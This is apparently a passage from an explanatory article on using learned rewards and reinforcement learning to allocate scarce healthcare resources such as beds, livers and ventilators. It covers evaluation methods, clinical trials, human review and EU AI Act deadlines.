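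Preferences may also depend on how scarce the resource is. Someone might want the sickest patients to come first when there are eight beds for ten patients, but want to save as many lives as possible when there are only two beds. A reward fitted at one level of scarcity can't represent this change.

The liver score is a real example of misallocation between populations. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with liver disease. This made the patients less likely to be offered a liver, because the score predicted that they would survive longer without a transplant if they had cancer. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score, and they were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the waiting list because they had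 died or become too ill.

Narayanan and colleagues explain that the score used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to a different data source. The patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A 2022 revision corrected the bias. The same bias can arise whenever designers fit a learned reward separately to each group and then compare the scores, as with the two hospitals in the first section.

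Training data can also leave out the cases that matter most. Murphy and Saenz trained a model on examples of good diagnosis that excluded all high-risk patients, and the model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model averaged 0.337 on all 200 test patients but −0.285 on the 14 at high risk. Reinforcement learning with extra credit for useful questions raised the high-risk average to 0.092 but lowered the overall average to 0.236. The model also came close to the best possible result less often, even with twelve attempts at each case. The training data were demonstrations rather than preference comparisons, but a preference survey with no emergencies would leave a similar gap.

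Designers can record the range of cases that respondents judged and have the system refer anyone outside it to a clinician. This rule would have referred the patient with the 90% risk. It is less useful when every feature is within its usual range but the combination is new. In a pandemic, so many patients might fall outside the range that staff would have to decide most cases themselves, with less time than usual.

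They can also ask in advance about several levels of scarcity. If there are six weights, using a separate set for normal times, a shortage and a crisis means estimating 18 weights, and people have to imagine a crisis they may never have seen. When UK intensive-care staff were asked to imagine unlimited resources, some seem to have misread the question. A hospital could instead prepare a short list of crisis policies and ask people to compare their predicted results, which takes fewer questions. It could ask again when a crisis came, since both the patients and people's views of them might have changed.

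## Testing a learned reward before use

A hospital can look for many of these failures before a policy allocates anything. It has to answer three separate questions:

- Does the reward predict judgements that it was not fitted to?
- Does the policy produce the results people wanted?
- Do the people affected accept those results?

Passing one test doesn't show that a learned reward will pass others. Fewer people died on the waiting list after the UK introduced its score for allocating donor livers, but a patient group had already objected to how the score would affect younger patients.

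### Predicting new judgements

Researchers test a learned reward by leaving some comparisons out of the fitting and checking how many of them it predicts correctly. In the heart transplant study, the fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the held-out answers. Even a perfect model would miss some, because people sometimes contradict themselves.

Measured accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Suppose a reward correctly predicts people's preferences in 97.5% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones. If four-fifths of the test pairs are easy, its overall accuracy is 90%. But a policy that fills 100 places from 1,000 patients depends on getting the order right around the hundredth place, where most comparisons are close. Test pairs should therefore include many patients near the expected cut-off.

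Researchers can also hold out all the answers from some respondents, or from everyone at one hospital, instead of a few answers from each person. This tests whether the reward predicts the views of people who were never asked, which matters because a policy usually affects many such people.

### Estimating results from old records

Off-policy evaluation addresses the second question by using old records to estimate what a new policy would achieve. Its simplest form, importance weighting, gives each past patient a weight:

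weight = probability of the patient's treatment under the new policy / probability under past practice

Suppose doctors sent 90% of similar patients to an ordinary ward and 10% to a high-dependency unit, which has more nurses per patient. A new policy would send half to each.

| | Ward | High-dependency unit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 900 | 100 |
| Survivors | 810 | 96 |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
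| Weighted survivors | 450 | 480 |

The estimated survival rate is (450 + 480) / 1,000, or 93%, compared with 90.6% in the records. Because a few patients now have large weights, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted patients. The 360 is called the effective sample size.

The method becomes unreliable when the new policy chooses actions that doctors rarely took. If doctors had sent only 10 of the 1,000 patients to the high-dependency unit and the new policy sent everyone there, each of the 10 would have a weight of 100. One extra death among them would lower the estimated survival rate by ten percentage points. If doctors had never used the unit for such patients, the records couldn't support an estimate.

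Repeated decisions make this worse because the weights multiply. A three-day stay with a new dose every four hours involves 18 decisions. If clinicians gave the recommended dose 80% of the time, independently at each step, only 1.8% of patients would receive it all 18 times. At 50%, only one patient in 262,144 would.

A shared budget also makes evaluation harder. If a nurse picked two of her 20 patients at random to call each week, a new policy's choices would match hers in one week out of 190, and in four consecutive weeks about once in 1.3 billion attempts. Researchers can evaluate each patient separately if calling one patient doesn't affect another's health, but this is less plausible for hospital beds. A high-dependency unit that had a 96% survival rate with 100 patients may not have the same rate with 500.

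Weighting also assumes that the records include every factor that affected both the doctors' choices and survival. If doctors favoured patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded this, the 96% reflects the patients' strength as well as the care they received. Other methods predict each patient's outcome with a model, or combine a model with weights. These can be more precise, but they can't correct for unrecorded factors either.

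### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records which doses of fluids and vasopressors to recommend for sepsis. The researchers estimated that its policy was better than the doctors', and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

That pattern doesn't show that the recommendations saved lives. Yunfan Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the central problem with such studies is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture. A patient's treatment may therefore match the recommendations because the patient is less ill. The later sepsis study that learned from discharge summaries had a similar weakness, since even distance from a random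 policy was associated with how long shock lasted.

Three of the AI Clinician's authors helped to write guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare the following year. Zhao cites the guidelines' advice that researchers should justify their choice of states, actions and outcomes on clinical grounds before comparing algorithms, and check whether the data cover the actions a policy recommends before optimising it.

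Other early studies made similar claims. A review by Liu and colleagues found 21 papers from 2010 to 2019 on reinforcement learning in intensive care, 16 of them on drug doses. One paper estimated that keeping blood glucose within the range its policy recommended would reduce deaths within 90 days from 31% to 24.7%. It simulated patients under the policy and assigned them the death rate of real patients whose situations had similar predicted values. But the real patients with high predicted values may have been healthier to begin with, and the estimate assumed that changing other patients' glucose would give them the same chance of survival. The review concluded that such systems still needed testing in real clinical settings.

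### The evidence ladder

Zhao, who also worked on the Decision-Language Model, arranges the evidence a healthcare policy needs as a ladder of six rungs. The last column of the table below applies them to intensive-care beds.

| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the real decision? | Doctors check whether the model includes patients whom nobody referred |
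| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Researchers check whether the records show how many beds were free |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected results? | Researchers compare several off-policy estimates with the results of a simple rule |
| Stress testing | Do the results survive plausible changes? | Researchers simulate a surge in patients or a shortage of nurses |
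| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | The hospital runs the policy silently, then holds a trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Staff check results for each group and can return to the old rules |

At the estimation stage, Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of off-policy estimate where possible, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions with too little data. Even millions of records may contain almost no evidence about a rare treatment for a rare condition. If the estimates disagree, researchers should report this instead of choosing the most favourable one. Agreement doesn't prove the estimates are right, because the methods share assumptions.

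Zhao also wants researchers to vary the weights in the reward as a main analysis. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the result shows a problem with the objective and doesn't establish which policy is best. For a learned reward, researchers could refit the weights to different samples of respondents and count how many patients would gain or lose a place each time.

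Researchers would publish each study's evidence on a card showing the highest rung reached, so that readers don't mistake a simulation for a clinical trial. These proposals come from a single-author preprint that reviews selected literature, and they don't include pass marks. The ladder also barely covers the third question. Stakeholders review the problem at the first rung, but no rung includes a check of whether the people affected accept the results.

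### Simulations, silent runs and trials

Simulation lets researchers test choices that would be dangerous to try on patients. They can first simulate the current rules and check that the results resemble what happened. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because a new policy may lead to situations the records hardly cover. The heart transplant and critical-care studies relied on simulators, so their results are predictions.

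In a silent run, the system makes recommendations about current patients, but staff don't see the recommendations and work as usual. A silent run can reveal that test results arrive too late to be useful, or that the policy would refuse far more patients from one district. Suppose the system silently picks two women for a nurse to call each week for half a year, and 40 of its 52 choices match hers. The hospital can examine the 12 disagreements, but it won't learn what would have happened if the nurse had called the women the system chose instead. None of the allocation studies described so far reports a silent run.

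A randomised trial can measure this difference. The closest example is an earlier field study of ARMMAN's phone calls, in which researchers randomly assigned women to calls chosen by a restless bandit or to other ways of running the service. Such trials produced the 30% estimate mentioned earlier, but they tested a fixed reward.

Participants in an allocation trial can compete for the same resources, which can bias the results. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns half its patients to a new score and half to the old one, but both groups share ten beds. If the new score tends to be higher, its patients will take beds from the others and have better outcomes, even if the score doesn't prioritize patients any better. When the resource is phone calls, giving each group its own budget solves this problem.

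For hospital beds, researchers can randomise whole hospitals instead, but they need many more patients. If 20 hospitals each treat 200 patients, and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between hospitals, the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 800 randomised individually. Hospitals could also alternate between policies in randomly chosen weeks, although a patient admitted under one policy may still occupy a bed when the next begins.

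For decisions that recur often and carry little risk, Zhao recommends micro-randomised trials. The system randomises each decision, such as whether to send somebody a reminder today, so one person contributes many comparisons. These trials usually measure an immediate response rather than a lasting benefit.

### Asking the people affected

Among the preference studies, the critical-care survey came closest to testing acceptance. Its participants compared the final recommendations, but they were online workers rather than people who needed a bed, and nobody asked them whether either recommendation was acceptable.

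A better test would show patients, relatives and staff the predicted results of the new policy beside those of the current one, including which groups lose. Researchers should also report the answers by group. If 80% of 500 patients accept a policy but nearly all the objectors live in remote villages, the overall figure would leave out the most important result. People should also see how the policy makes individual decisions, since someone may approve of the overall results but object to a system that can't explain a refusal.

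### Relying less on the reward

Designers can also limit the harm from a mistaken reward by turning some requirements into hard constraints. Zhao warns against representing clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because an optimiser can trade a penalty against other gains. If an unsafe transfer subtracts 10 points and each extra patient treated adds 0.5, the optimiser will accept the transfer when it allows 21 more patients to be treated. A hard constraint forbids the transfer whatever the gain. Somebody still has to choose the constraints, and a badly chosen one can lead to deaths.

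Another approach is to let a clinician choose among patients whose scores are nearly equal. Suppose three patients score 2.15, 2.05 and 1.40, and the hospital treats differences of up to 0.2 as too small to matter. The system would offer the clinician the first two. If the learned reward is right, each such choice lowers the total score by at most 0.2 points, but 100 of them could lower it by up to 20.

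The margin should reflect how uncertain the scores are. If it has to include every patient, the reward can't be used to choose between them. Doctors could also use their freedom to favour the same kind of patient each time, so the hospital should record their choices or draw lots.

### Does human review catch mistakes?

A queue for human review gives staff more control, but they may accept a wrong recommendation without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. They may also stop paying attention after too many alerts. Zhao cites research on both problems and notes that they can cause harm even when the model is accurate. He also warns that a plausible explanation of a recommendation doesn't prove the model reached it that way.

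Override rates don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes, because they count good advice that doctors ignored as well as bad advice that they rejected.

Review can add errors. Suppose 2 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers correct one of them but also wrongly change 5% of the 98 correct ones. Errors then rise from 2 to about 6. If 20 of the 100 were wrong and reviewers corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, errors would fall from 20 to 14. Sending reviewers the cases in which the system is most likely to be wrong therefore makes sense, provided the system can identify them.

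None of the allocation studies described so far measured how many mistakes reviewers catch. A hospital could measure this by planting 60 wrong recommendations in a training exercise. If staff caught 45, their detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reviewers also need results for whole groups, because someone who checks one liver patient at a time can't see that younger patients are waiting longer.

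### A written objective with a fairness term

Designers can also write the reward themselves instead of learning it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a hand-written objective for allocating ventilators. The objective adds 1 point for each patient who leaves hospital alive, deducts 1 for each who dies, and deducts a small amount for using a ventilator. A fairness term penalises differences between the racial and ethnic mix of patients who need ventilators and that of patients who get them.

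As hard constraints, the policy can't use more ventilators than the hospital has or take one from a patient who still needs it. US guidelines differ on the second rule. New York's allow staff to withdraw a ventilator based on an organ failure score, while Maryland's contain no such mechanism.

The researchers used records of 11,773 intensive-care admissions in which patients received a ventilator. They trained the policy on admissions up to July 2021 and tested it on those from October 2021 to January 2023. The table shows results with 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85. Survival is scaled so that 100% is the number of survivors with no shortage and 0% means that nobody survives.

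| Rule | Survival | Black patients given a ventilator | White patients given a ventilator | Lowest group rate as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| Organ-failure score | 80.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 92.4% |
| Score, other illnesses and age | 82.0% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| Trained policy without fairness term | 84.8% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
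| Trained policy with fairness term | 85.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

The fairness term reduced the gap between Black and White patients from 12 percentage points to about 3, and survival rose slightly. A policy trained only to save lives should do at least as well on survival, so the rise probably means that training without the fairness term didn't find the best policy.

Everyone in the records got a ventilator, so the data contain no evidence about what happens to patients who are refused one. In their simulation, Li and colleagues make the strong assumption that these patients die immediately. If some would survive with other treatment, the policy could overstate the benefit of ventilating them. The researchers relaxed this assumption in a further test and report that their method still did better than the existing rules.

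An objective like this is easier to check than a learned one. For instance, the published formula adds the fairness term with a positive weight, which would reward unequal shares, but the results suggest that the code subtracted it. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give equal access. The researchers could show people the survival rates and group shares for several settings of that weight and ask which they prefer. This would use human judgement for that one choice and leave the rest of the objective open to inspection.

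### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, and to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. It also lists systems that set priorities for sending emergency services or triage emergency patients, because they make decisions in situations critical to people's life and health (Recital 58).

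The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of high-risk systems: those that divide limited home-care hours among eligible people, rank applicants for social housing, or prioritise patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. A system that does assess patients clinically may instead count as a medical device, which a different part of the Act covers. None of the examples covers organ allocation, so its status under Annex III is less clear.

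Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission classes a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk even though a case handler receives the recommendation, but it exempts a tool that only summarises medical reports if the case handler must also review the relevant information in the originals. These examples are guidance and don't have the force of law. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June.

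The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, gives the same dates and says they don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

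The duties generally cover a system already in use when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public hospital that introduces an allocation system before December 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the duties apply, unless it significantly changes the system's design.
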